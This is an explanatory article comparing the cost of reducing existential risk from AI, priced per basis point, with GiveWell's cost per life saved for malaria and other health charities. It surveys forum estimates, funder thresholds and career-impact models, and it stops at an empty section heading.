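# Comparing the cost of reducing AI risk with GiveWell's cost per life saved

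## What do the two figures measure, and how is one converted into the other?

Some donors and researchers compare spending on AI safety with spending on global health by putting both in one unit, usually dollars per life saved. The global health figure generally comes from GiveWell, a US nonprofit that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar and publishes its calculations. The AI figure starts from an estimate of how much a given sum would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. AI safety here covers both policy work and technical research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Most of the published comparisons come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time.

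GiveWell's estimates suggest that a $5,000 donation to a malaria charity will save about one life, probably a small child's. The same donation to AI safety will almost certainly save no lives, though it has a minute chance of helping to save all of humanity.

### How GiveWell arrives at a cost per life

Protecting a child from malaria for a season costs about $7, but saving a child's life this way costs thousands of dollars, because most of the children who get antimalarial drugs would have survived without them. GiveWell (2024) shows how to convert the first figure into the second for a program in Nigeria, where the charity Malaria Consortium gives young children monthly courses of the drugs during the months when malaria spreads most.

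One course costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 of them. Each child needs 4.4 courses on average for the season, so the money covers 498 children. Treating them also slows the spread of malaria to older children nearby. Among the treated children and these older children, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year without the program. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would fall in the season. Studies suggest the medicine prevents 46% of these, or 1.3 deaths.

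The last step adjusts for how other funders respond. When GiveWell's donors put $3,000 into malaria medicine, some other funders move part of their own money elsewhere, and GiveWell subtracts the good that this money would have done. This lowers the estimate from 1.3 lives saved to 1.0 and raises the cost per life saved from about $2,300 to $3,000. A fair comparison would make the same subtraction for AI safety, where a new donation can also free another funder's money for something else.

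GiveWell also has to estimate how many deaths to expect without a program. For its largest grant to date, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it combined two international mortality databases with a household survey that asked women about their children's births and deaths. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* also describes a cross-check against tissue samples from Sierra Leone, where malaria played a part in around 43% of deaths. GiveWell considered this broadly similar to its own figure of 56% for the DRC.

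Costs vary between programs and places. GiveWell's (2021) guide to its impact estimates, updated in November 2025, gives the average cost per life saved for its four top charities over 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets. GiveWell estimates around $3,500 per life for a malaria medicine grant in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 for one in Togo. A donor's next dollar may also do less than the average dollar. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, the first $1 million for nets saves lives at $5,000 each and the next $2 million at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but someone who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life.

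A rough check shows that $5,000 per life is a reasonable round figure for what GiveWell believes. GiveWell directed more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 and estimates that this money will save about 340,000 lives, or roughly $4,300 per life. The DRC grant is expected to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Both results use the number of lives from GiveWell's models, so neither is independent evidence, and GiveWell warns readers not to take its estimates literally.

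Some programs raise incomes or treat disabilities, so GiveWell scores every outcome in units of value instead of choosing grants by cost per life alone. Doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit, and GiveWell (2025) assigns 127 units to preventing the death of a child aged one to four. It then compares each program's value per dollar with a fixed benchmark of about 0.003 units, its estimate of the good done by giving a dollar in cash to someone living on $2.15 a day. A program that does eight times as much good per dollar scores "8x".

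In its 2025 grant year, GiveWell generally considered programs that scored at least 8x, and the $418 million it granted averaged about 16x. In 2026 it lowered the threshold to 6x because it expected to have more money to give. For a program whose only benefit is saving children aged one to four, 8x corresponds to about $5,300 per life saved and 16x to about $2,600. Real programs have other benefits. For example, higher earnings later in life make up 20% to 35% of the modeled benefit of malaria medicine in Nigeria. Older sources give the same scale in multiples of "cash", meaning cash transfers by the charity GiveDirectly. GiveWell dropped that label in November 2025, after new research led it to rate GiveDirectly's program three to four times higher than before, but kept the unit about the same size.

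### From a basis point to a life

Existential risk is the chance of an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future value. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off...*, a question on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), Linch Zhang (2021) defined an existential catastrophe as one that permanently holds the value of the future below 50% of what it could have been. Extinction is one example, and a permanent worldwide tyranny could be another.

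Zhang asked what it would be worth to remove one basis point of this risk. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of probability, or 1 in 10,000, so lowering the risk from 3% to 2.99% removes one. This is an absolute reduction, which is easy to confuse with a relative one. As *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk, Part 1* explains, a 10% relative reduction takes a risk of 20% to 18%, while an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points takes it to 10%. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and expects a project to cut it by 1% in relative terms expects the project to remove 10 basis points. Reading that 1% as absolute would give 100 basis points and make the project look ten times as effective.

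The conversion into lives is a short expected-value calculation, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

cost per present life = C / (p × q × N)

C is the cost of the work, and p is the absolute reduction in existential risk it achieves. The chance that an existential catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill everyone is q, and N is the number of people alive. With q = 1 and N = 8 billion, reducing the risk by one basis point saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected lives. The formula leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts them will accept a much higher price for the same reduction in risk.

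| Price of one basis point | Cost per present life | Expected lives saved by $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $125 | 40 |
| $1 billion | $1,250 | 4 |
| $4 billion | $5,000 | 1 |
| $20 billion | $25,000 | 0.2 |

The two causes break even if lowering the chance of human extinction by one basis point costs $4 billion. One reply to Zhang reached $3.5 billion by the same reasoning, using 7 billion people and $5,000 a life. The break-even price is proportional to GiveWell's figure, so it is $2.8 billion at $3,500 a life and $4.4 billion at $5,500. A $5,000 donation breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 billion. No one could measure an effect that small, so people who make these comparisons usually reason about large sums and scale down.

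The table converts prices but doesn't show that anyone can reduce risk at those prices. The forum essay *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* compared $125 to $1,250 per life saved by reducing existential risk with $4,500 for GiveWell's charities. It took the range from a proposed fund that would aim to reduce existential risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points) for $100 million to $1 billion. Joshua TM, a grantmaker in biosecurity, objected in the comments that this was a proposed funding threshold, which states what would be worth paying. If someone proposes that GiveWell should support any program that saves a life for $500, it does not follow that such programs exist. The objection is right, and it applies to every row of the table until someone estimates what the work achieves.

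### Survivors, ages and timing

The table sets q at 1, which assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everyone. An AI system that seized permanent control of the world might do that, or it might leave most people alive under conditions they could never change. If these two outcomes are equally likely, q is 0.5 and reducing the risk by one basis point saves 400,000 lives in expectation. A price of $1 billion per basis point then comes to $2,500 per life instead of $1,250, and the break-even price falls to $2 billion per basis point. This calculation assumes that no one dies in the non-extinction outcome, so it probably undercounts deaths.

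For some projects, even 8 billion is too high a value for N. Joshua TM pointed out that certain projects don't prevent a catastrophe but only keep it from causing extinction. Suppose a pandemic kills 99% of humanity and a refuge keeps the last 80 million people from dying out. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point in this way saves 8,000 expected present lives, and if it costs $1 billion, that is $125,000 per life. The $100 million to $1 billion range was based partly on refuges, so the essay's author added a note that the estimate perhaps deserved a moderate penalty.

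Another omission has the opposite effect. Work against extinction often also reduces the risk of smaller disasters, which are far more likely. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), a forum post, counted only the benefit to existing people. A commenter on the post gave the example of engineered pathogens and would not have been surprised if this side benefit raised the total tenfold. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the same research also prevents lesser accidents and misuse.

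Age matters because GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, while extinction would kill people of all ages. The charities also save some older people. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2024), a write-up of a grant for nets in four countries, estimates that the grant will avert 17,000 deaths among children under five and 10,000 among older children and adults. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* says that the model for malaria medicine assumes a saved child returns to average life expectancy. Sixty further years is a plausible round number. The 2018 post estimated the loss from extinction at 32.5 years per person by subtracting the world's mean age, 38, from its life expectancy, 70.5. The post called this estimate very naive, and it is probably too low, since people who have reached 38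 can expect to live past the average for newborns.

On these numbers, GiveWell's $5,000 per life saved works out to about $83 per year of life. One basis point, with q = 1, is worth 26 million life-years. The $1 billion row of the table then changes as follows.

| $1 billion per basis point | AI safety | GiveWell's charities | Advantage of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, q = 1 | $1,250 | $5,000 | 4.0 times |
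| Lives, q = 0.5 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 2.0 times |
| Life-years, q = 1 | $38 | $83 | 2.2 times |
| Life-years, q = 0.5 | $77 | $83 | 1.1 times |

Together, the two adjustments lower the break-even price from $4 billion to about $1.1 billion per basis point, so a fourfold advantage for AI safety almost disappears.

Another way to account for age, besides counting life-years, is to use GiveWell's own weights. These rise from 84 units for a newborn to 134 for a child of five, then fall to 12 for people over 80. A forty-year-old, who is close to the world's mean age, gets 86. If we use 86 for the average person, one life lost to extinction counts for about two-thirds as much as a malaria death at ages one to four, and the break-even price with q = 1 is $2.7 billion.

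In early 2019, however, GiveWell used weights chosen by its staff, which put an adult's death at 85 and a child's at 48. The same calculation with those weights gives a break-even of about $7 billion. GiveWell changed its weights after a survey of some 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. It took the finer age differences from a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell describes the resulting weights as unsatisfactory and unfinished. So age can move the comparison in either direction, depending on a moral judgment that GiveWell has reversed within the past decade.

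Timing has a similar effect. Nearly everyone now alive will die of something else within a century, and the rest will be old. If a catastrophe came when only half of today's people were still living, N would be 4 billion and the cost per present life would double, before any allowance for the survivors' shorter remaining lives. Someone who expects the danger from AI within ten years can almost ignore this effect, but for a catastrophe late in the century it removes most of the benefit to people alive today. The 2018 post noted that the effect also depends on whose deaths count. A bomb with a thousand-year timer harms no one now living, yet many people would say it harms whoever is there when it goes off. On that view, everyone killed in a later catastrophe counts in full, and N is the population at the time.

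All of these adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about p. The 2018 post assumed that $1 billion would cut extinction risk by 1% in relative terms, and applied the cut to a single year's risk of 1 in 10,000. With the 7.6 billion people then alive, the formula above gives about $130,000 per life. A commenter on the post also assumed a 1% cut for $1 billion, but applied it to a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and got $125 per life.

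## How much should a donor pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points?

Published answers range from about $5 million to $100 trillion. Much of the spread comes from people pricing different things, and the rest comes from guesswork.

Zhang asked the question in November 2021 to help research groups such as Rethink Priorities decide which risks to study. Suppose that cutting existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, is worth $100 million. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about 1 in 1,000,000, or a hundredth of a basis point, so eliminating it would be worth $1 million. If every realistic asteroid project costs far more than that, researchers can turn to other risks. Ord's figure for climate change is 1 in 1,000, or 10 basis points, so eliminating that risk would be worth $1 billion.

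Zhang himself would fund work at about $100 million per basis point if further research was unlikely to change the estimate much. At $300 million, he leaned towards funding work that couldn't wait, and otherwise wanted more research first. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding, though he would still support research and small early grants because more money might arrive later and make such projects affordable. He would refuse to fund work that cost far more than $10 billion per basis point.

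Zhang reached his estimate by working backwards from one project, which he declined to name. Over the previous few years, people had gone from rejecting the project to accepting it, without much new evidence about it. Zhang started from its price and raised it twice, because he suspected that he thought better of the project than grantmakers did and because he expected the movement to have more money than the starting price implied. A friend of his divided all the movement's funds by the remaining risk, adjusted for diminishing returns, and got slightly smaller numbers.

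In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his figures were off-the-cuff and "very not robust". He now saw more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, and he worried about people basing large decisions or further literature on his numbers.

### The other answers

Kirsten Horton gave the $3.5 billion answer mentioned earlier, which counts only present lives. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, extended her method to future people with this formula:

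price of one basis point = 0.0001 × N × X / d

N is the number of people alive at any time, X is what a donor would pay per person, and d is how much less each year counts than the year before. If N is 7 billion, X is $5,000 and d is 5%, the price is $70 billion. If N is 10 billion, X is $10,000 and d is 3%, it is $333 billion. Lowering d from 3% to 0.01% raises the price to $100 trillion, about one year of world output.

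The formula's units don't match, because it counts X once per person per year, but $5,000 is GiveWell's cost to save a whole life. Using the $83 per year of life calculated earlier reduces the $70 billion to about $1.2 billion. That is less than Horton's figure because a 5% discount rate makes the entire future worth only 20 years at today's value.

Simon Skade estimated how much existential risk would rise if effective altruists lost money they already had. He assumed that they had $50 billion and that existential risk over the next century was 10%. He guessed that losing $2 billion would raise the risk to 10.13%, an increase of 13 basis points, or about $154 million per basis point. He also guessed that losing all $50 billion would raise it to 17%, or about $71 million per basis point. By these estimates, the next dollar reduces risk a bit less than half as much as the average dollar.

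Zach Stein-Perlman tried a similar test. He first thought that $50 million of well-directed money could buy a basis point of risk reduction. Then he asked whether he would take that much away from existing work to get a basis point, and lowered his figure to $25 million, or $50 million if the money was only as well directed as is typical. He suspected that other people's answers were too high because they had only asked what price they would feel comfortable defending.

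William Kiely arrived at $34 million to $340 million by working backward from an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit. Todd expected the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants, many of them in AI safety, to protect humanity's long-run prospects, to do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as a global health fund. Kiely assumed that Todd was right and that global health grants save a life for $4,250. Cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 800,000 people alive today, so he multiplied 800,000 by $4,250 and divided by 10 and by 100. Kiely called this the wrong method, and the result contains no evidence about existential risk beyond Todd's opinion.

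Oliver Habryka, who evaluated grants for the same fund, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion, and thought the figure for the next dollar spent was probably higher. He thought funders were already backing much better projects but saw little hope of scaling those up. He also thought the movement had plenty of money but was short of other things, while Stein-Perlman thought that losing even $50 million would hurt. Their answers differ at least twentyfold, partly because they disagreed about whether money was scarce.

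### The last dollar

One much higher figure came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. A funder that plans to spend all its money eventually can compare each grant today with its "last dollar", the least effective grant it expects to make before the money runs out. If today's grant does less good per dollar, the funder should keep the money for later.

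Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that the last dollar spent on protecting the long-run future would reduce existential risk at a rate of about $200 trillion per world saved. Zhang divided this by 10,000 and got $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points. The figure puzzled him because it was far above his own numbers and above what Open Philanthropy's grants seemed to imply.

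The estimate was based on research and development to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend all its money on the long-run future without relying on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. To be conservative, it picked a project that looked robust and could absorb billions. Cotra believed that AI work was more cost-effective. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the forum, Cotra (2021) said she was now trying to estimate how much AI risk the last dollar would remove. The $20 billion is best read as a pessimistic case, the price at which Open Philanthropy could still buy risk reduction if nothing better turned up.

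A commenter in Zhang's thread argued that even this price "blows eg GiveWell out of the water". Another replied that it comes to $25,000 per present life saved, about five times what GiveWell's charities need. The second commenter still preferred the $20 billion project, out of concern for future generations, but called that a claim about values, not an empirical one. The first then narrowed the claim to people who already think the long-term future matters a lot. The narrower claim is correct, because GiveWell's charities save more present lives per dollar than a project at Cotra's figure would.

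Vasco Grilo later collected the answers that he thought reflected the most that respondents would actually pay. He left out Horton's and Sempere's because he thought their prices were higher than they would really accept. The last column below shows each price divided by 800,000 lives.

| Answer | Basis points per $1 billion | Price of one basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiely | 10 | $100 million | $125 |
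| Skade | 6 | $167 million | $208 |
| Zhang | 3.33 | $300 million | $375 |
| Habryka | 1 | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| Anonymous | 1 | $1 billion | $1,250 |
| Open Philanthropy | 0.05 | $20 billion | $25,000 |
| Median | 2.17 | $460 million | $576 |

The table doesn't show how wide some of the ranges were. The anonymous person gave a range of $100 million to $10 billion. The median also depends on whether it is calculated in basis points per dollar, as Grilo did, or in dollars per basis point, which gives $650 million.

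Grilo used the median as Zhang had intended. He estimated that a climate fund run by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, removes 0.64 basis points per $1 billion, about a third of the bar. He concluded that climate work is not among the best ways to reduce existential risk, and the fund's manager agreed. A commenter objected that most of the bars applied to the grants funders were making at the time, while Open Philanthropy's applied to its last dollar. The commenter argued that the last dollar is the right comparison for urgent work, because a project that a funder would eventually support does more good now than later. Grilo replied that Open Philanthropy's number was lower mostly because it was an underestimate.

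### Three different prices

Sempere returned to the problem in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote for SoGive, a British charity evaluator. He distinguished three meanings of a price on existential risk: what survival is worth, what price would match global health charities, and what the best available project costs. Good headphones, for example, were worth at least $6,000 to him in productivity and mental health, and he would have paid that if he had no other option. But excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake.

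Governments routinely use the first kind of price. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies standard US cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They argue that this figure is a low bar, though they don't derive it, and give 0.5 points as their better estimate.

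Since at least 5 in 9 people would die in such a catastrophe, a cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million at the low end, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At that value, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test, even without counting people outside the United States or most of the benefit to future generations.

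The $400 billion package would not meet GiveWell's standard for cost per life saved. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. With Shulman and Thornley's better estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's figure. A government that would otherwise spend the money on road safety should buy the package, but a donor who would otherwise buy malaria nets and counts only present lives should not. The best parts of the package may, however, be far cheaper per life saved than the average.

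Such a donor needs the second price, which is $4 billion per basis point before any adjustments. A further adjustment lowers the value of saving a child from malaria. A commenter on a SoGive post pointed out that if everyone dies in five years, a child saved today gains five years of life instead of forty. For someone who sees a 10% chance of that, a saved life is worth about a tenth less, and the break-even price rises by roughly the same proportion.

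The second price is useless as a guide once future generations are counted. SoGive estimated that extinction would mean the loss of between 8 billion and 5 × 10^55 lives, where the higher figure includes many kinds of beings in a very large future. At £5,000 per life, cutting the risk by one basis point is then worth between £4 billion and £2.5 × 10^55. The upper value far exceeds all the money in the world, which is between £10^13 and £10^14.

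Assumptions about later centuries matter almost as much. SoGive considered a future of 800,000 years and 10^14 people, in which raising the chance of surviving the whole period by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth £50 trillion. But humanity would have to lower its risk per century from Ord's 1 in 6 to about 1 in 900 to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting that long. When SoGive spread the value over that whole reduction, a basis point off this century's risk was worth only £30 billion. It tentatively chose £750 million, the median of a list of forum answers. The list included Zhang's answer, and he had warned about this kind of reuse.

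Sempere recommends the third price for choosing between existential risk projects, and he sets one threshold below it and one above. The lower threshold is what a basis point would cost if the whole community spent all its money and brought the risk to zero. He puts the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30%, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point, or $7 per present life. Funders should readily pay for anything cheaper. The threshold scales with the money available, so ten times as much would raise it to $54 million if the risk stayed the same.

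Sempere bases his upper threshold on the largest effort humanity could plausibly mount against a danger such as misaligned AI. He assumes that 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $3 billion per basis point, but the distribution is very wide and its mean is $6.6 billion. Sempere admits that a limit on what civilization could spend doesn't strictly apply to a small donor, who may care more about the future. He keeps it as a warning sign, arguing that a project with a higher cost per basis point could never solve the problem, even with all of humanity behind it.

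Most of the forum answers look much closer together once sorted this way. Zhang, Skade, Stein-Perlman and Habryka were all trying to give the third price, and their answers range from $25 million to $1 billion. The whole range is below the $4 billion break-even, but its top is only just below the $1.1 billion that remains after adjusting for survivors and age. If money buys risk reduction at these prices, AI safety beats GiveWell even when counting only present lives. But the answers mostly record what people would be willing to pay, based on intuition rather than evidence about what the money would achieve.

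### What funders use in practice

The biggest funder has a numerical bar for global health but none for existential risk. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* puts the bar at around 2,000x, or $50 per year of healthy life, based on valuing a healthy year at $100,000. In Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025), for example, a tuberculosis trial cleared the bar with a score of about 3,000x. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth about 26 million life-years for people alive today, so the same bar would justify paying up to $1.3 billion for it, though the funder doesn't make this conversion.

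Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* describes a ranking of grants for AI and other catastrophic risks, from tier 1, the best, to tier 5, the worst it will consider. Holden Karnofsky (2023) explained how the ranking began in *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, ending the grantmaking of several funders connected to it, and a fall in Meta's share price shrank Open Philanthropy's own resources. Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would keep if they could make only one, then worked out how far down the list a sustainable budget would reach. Tiers 1 to 4 covered about 40% of past spending, and adding tier 5, which would now be funded only under certain conditions, raised this to 70%.

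Karnofsky agreed that in theory a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every grant, perhaps as a reduction in existential risk. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results had never convinced him enough to overrule his more informal judgments. Doing it well would take far more time than anyone had yet put in, and he preferred to spend that time finding and evaluating grants.

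Sempere decided against using the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark, although small donors can give to it directly. The fund spends around an hour on each grant, and he thought the value of its grants could vary a hundredfold between years. Each extra dollar also does noticeably less good than the one before, so the benchmark would change whenever the fund's income changed.

The money available has changed a lot since 2021, and the third price should have changed with it. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Cari Tuna, who funds the organization with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS (2026) that over $200 million of this came from other donors. The organization is now advertising, through its *Project Tailwind*, for people to start ambitious AI safety projects. Its *Request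 for Proposals* (2026) for global health mentions billions of dollars in new philanthropic capital that may soon arrive.

Much of that capital depends on AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, both put the coming wave of giving at $40 billion, and Stan tied it to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude had estimated a 10% chance of this, and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the established funders are also heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash would shrink both old and new money and push the bar back up, as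 in 2022.

How much a grant must reduce extinction risk depends heavily on the price chosen. According to Stan, a $36 million grant funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. To match GiveWell at $4 billion per basis point, the grant has to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.1 million. The required reduction is about 1 in 28,000 at Zhang's $100 million per basis point, and about 1 in 1,500 at Sempere's lower threshold.

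## How much AI risk does a dollar of safety work remove?

No organization publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities the way GiveWell does for health charities. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked the EA Forum for such estimates. His hypothetical example was that giving a group $10 million would cut extinction risk from AI by 0.01% to 0.1%. If those figures are percentage points, that would be $1.25 to $12.50 per life saved, counting only people alive today.

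Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such a number with anything close to GiveWell's rigor. Someone could make a very rough estimate, but they would have to invent several inputs that readers would disagree about, and changing those inputs would radically change the result. He still thought people should try more often.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, added that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. A line of research can fall out of fashion in a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. A commenter from Manifund, a funding platform, thought large funders had little reason to publish their analyses, since they get money whether or not they do, and criticism causes trouble in a tight-knit field. Manifund later published an analysis of AI safety YouTube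 channels, but in April 2026 it had no others planned.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, uses cost-effectiveness estimates. It compares technical research, policy work and efforts to bring people into the field to find the best use of an additional donation. A staff member described the method as a bit different from GiveWell's. Most public estimates come from forum posts, and a few come from academic papers.

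### Guessing what a large sum would achieve

The simplest estimates pick a sum of money and guess how much of the problem it would solve. In one forum exchange, a commenter began by calculating the break-even point for $500 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by then. GiveWell's charities could save about 100,000 children with that money. To save as many people alive today, another $500 million spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by 100,000 in 8 billion, or 0.125 basis points.

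The other person in the exchange was sceptical and offered four numbers:

- an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, arrives in our lifetime
- a 5% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe
- a 10% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone
- 1% as the share of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI do what people intend, that Open Philanthropy's money had solved

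Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of 0.4 basis points, or 320,000 expected lives saved at about $1,560 each. That is 3.2 times as cost-effective as GiveWell, though the sceptic put it at 4 times. The first commenter thought the 5% and the 10% were both somewhat low, but agreed that the case was unclear with these numbers.

The 1% is the weakest input because it describes what past spending achieved, and the next $500 million would probably achieve less. If the other three numbers stay the same, AI safety work costs less per life saved than GiveWell's charities as long as the new spending solves more than about 0.3% of the problem.

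Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used the same method in *The case for strong longtermism*. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and guessed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would remove 0.1 basis points of risk, at a cost of $12,500 per present life saved. This is about three times their figure of $4,000 per life for malaria nets.

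"The Case for Strong Longtermism" counts future people and concludes that money for AI safety does far more good than money for malaria nets. On its most restricted estimate of humanity's future, 10^14 lives, $100 for AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 for nets saves 0.025. On its main estimate of 10^24 lives, $100 for AI safety does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

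Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% as a highly conservative estimate of the risk, since the experts they cite mostly put it at 1% to 10%. A risk of 5% would lower the cost to $250 per present life, making AI safety more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities even without counting future generations. Greaves and MacAskill had no similar range for the share of the risk that safety spending would remove, which they assume is 1%, and they say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

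### Dividing up the work of the whole field

Other estimates start with the combined effect of everyone working on AI safety and divide it by the number of people. A 2023 forum post did this in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million absolute chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 of them make a basis point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 expected lives. Saving that many lives at GiveWell's $5,000 each would cost $40 million.

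The post contains two estimates of the risk one more career would avert. In the first, growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points of risk and each new person contributes equally, so each career averts 10 microdooms. In the second, a field of 100,000 would remove 20 points, but each new person contributes less than the one before, and the next career averts 49 microdooms.

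These results are equivalent to giving GiveWell's charities $400 million to $2 billion. If a career lasts 40 years and costs $100,000 a year, AI safety work saves the life of someone alive today for $10 to $50.

The post also reported an average of 286 microdooms averted per person already in the field. It got this figure by assuming that 350 people were together removing 10 percentage points of risk and dividing that total by 350, so the average is only as reliable as the assumption. In the model, 10% of those people have 90% of the impact, and the median person averts only 31 microdooms.

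Dividing a total in this way also overstates what the next person will add. Taylor (2022), in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, assumed a 10% chance that the research community would avert disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, and divided that by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. On the microdoom post's curve of diminishing returns, if it starts from a single person, the first 350 people also remove about 10 percentage points of risk. They avert an average of close to 290 microdooms each, but the next person averts only 49, about a sixth as much.

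Sempere made a more cautious estimate of this kind in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he wrote a few years before posting it on the forum in July 2026. He used four inputs:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the AI safety community | 0.01% to 2% |
| People in the community | 300 to 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years |

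A computer simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and calculated the cost of reducing AI risk by one basis point each time. The median cost was $26.7 million, or $33 per present life, but the mean was $93.8 billion, or about $117,000 per present life.

The mean cost per basis point is so high because in some draws the community removes almost no risk, and dividing the cost by such a small reduction gives an enormous figure. Suppose that spending $100 million is equally likely to remove 10 basis points or 0.001. The cost per basis point is then either $10 million or $100 billion, with a mean of about $50 billion. But the money removes about 5 basis points on average, so a donor who makes many such bets will pay about $20 million per basis point.

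A donor who wants the highest expected value should therefore average the risk removed per dollar, not the dollars per unit of risk. Sempere's simulation gives a mean of 0.136 basis points per $1 million, which is $7.4 million per basis point and $9 per present life. Depending on which mean the donor uses, AI safety's cost per life is either more than 20 times GiveWell's or less than 1/500 of it. The $9 figure relies heavily on the most optimistic draws. It also describes the average person in the field, and if the next person achieves only a sixth as much, the cost rises to about $54 per present life.

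The weakest input is again the risk removed. Sempere wrote in a footnote that the true figure was definitely below 5% but not completely insignificant, so he chose 2% as a reasonable upper limit. The microdoom post's figure of 10 percentage points for 350 people is five times that limit. SoGive suspected that Sempere's range was too low. Sempere also counted only the good that the community does and left out the chance that it does harm.

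A post from April 2026 on LessWrong, a discussion site with many AI safety researchers among its readers, shows how far apart one person's estimates can be. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a deliberately low estimate and a median one:

| | Low | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of work | 20 | 5 |
| Effect on the risk | 1% chance of a 1% cut | 50% chance of a 5% cut |
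| Years until extinction | 30 | 10 |
| Lives saved per researcher per year | about 1 | about 25,000 |

If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, saving a life costs about $100,000 on the low estimate and $4 on the median. The post compares one researcher's work for a year, at the median estimate, to donating £62.5 million a year, using a charity's claim that £2,500 saves a life.

Both estimates multiply the cut in risk by all the years of life that extinction would destroy, but not by the chance of extinction. This treats extinction as certain unless safety work prevents it. If the chance is 10% and the cuts are relative, both estimates overstate the benefit tenfold. Correcting this raises the cost per life to $40 for the median estimate and $1 million for the low estimate.

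### Doubling the amount of safety work

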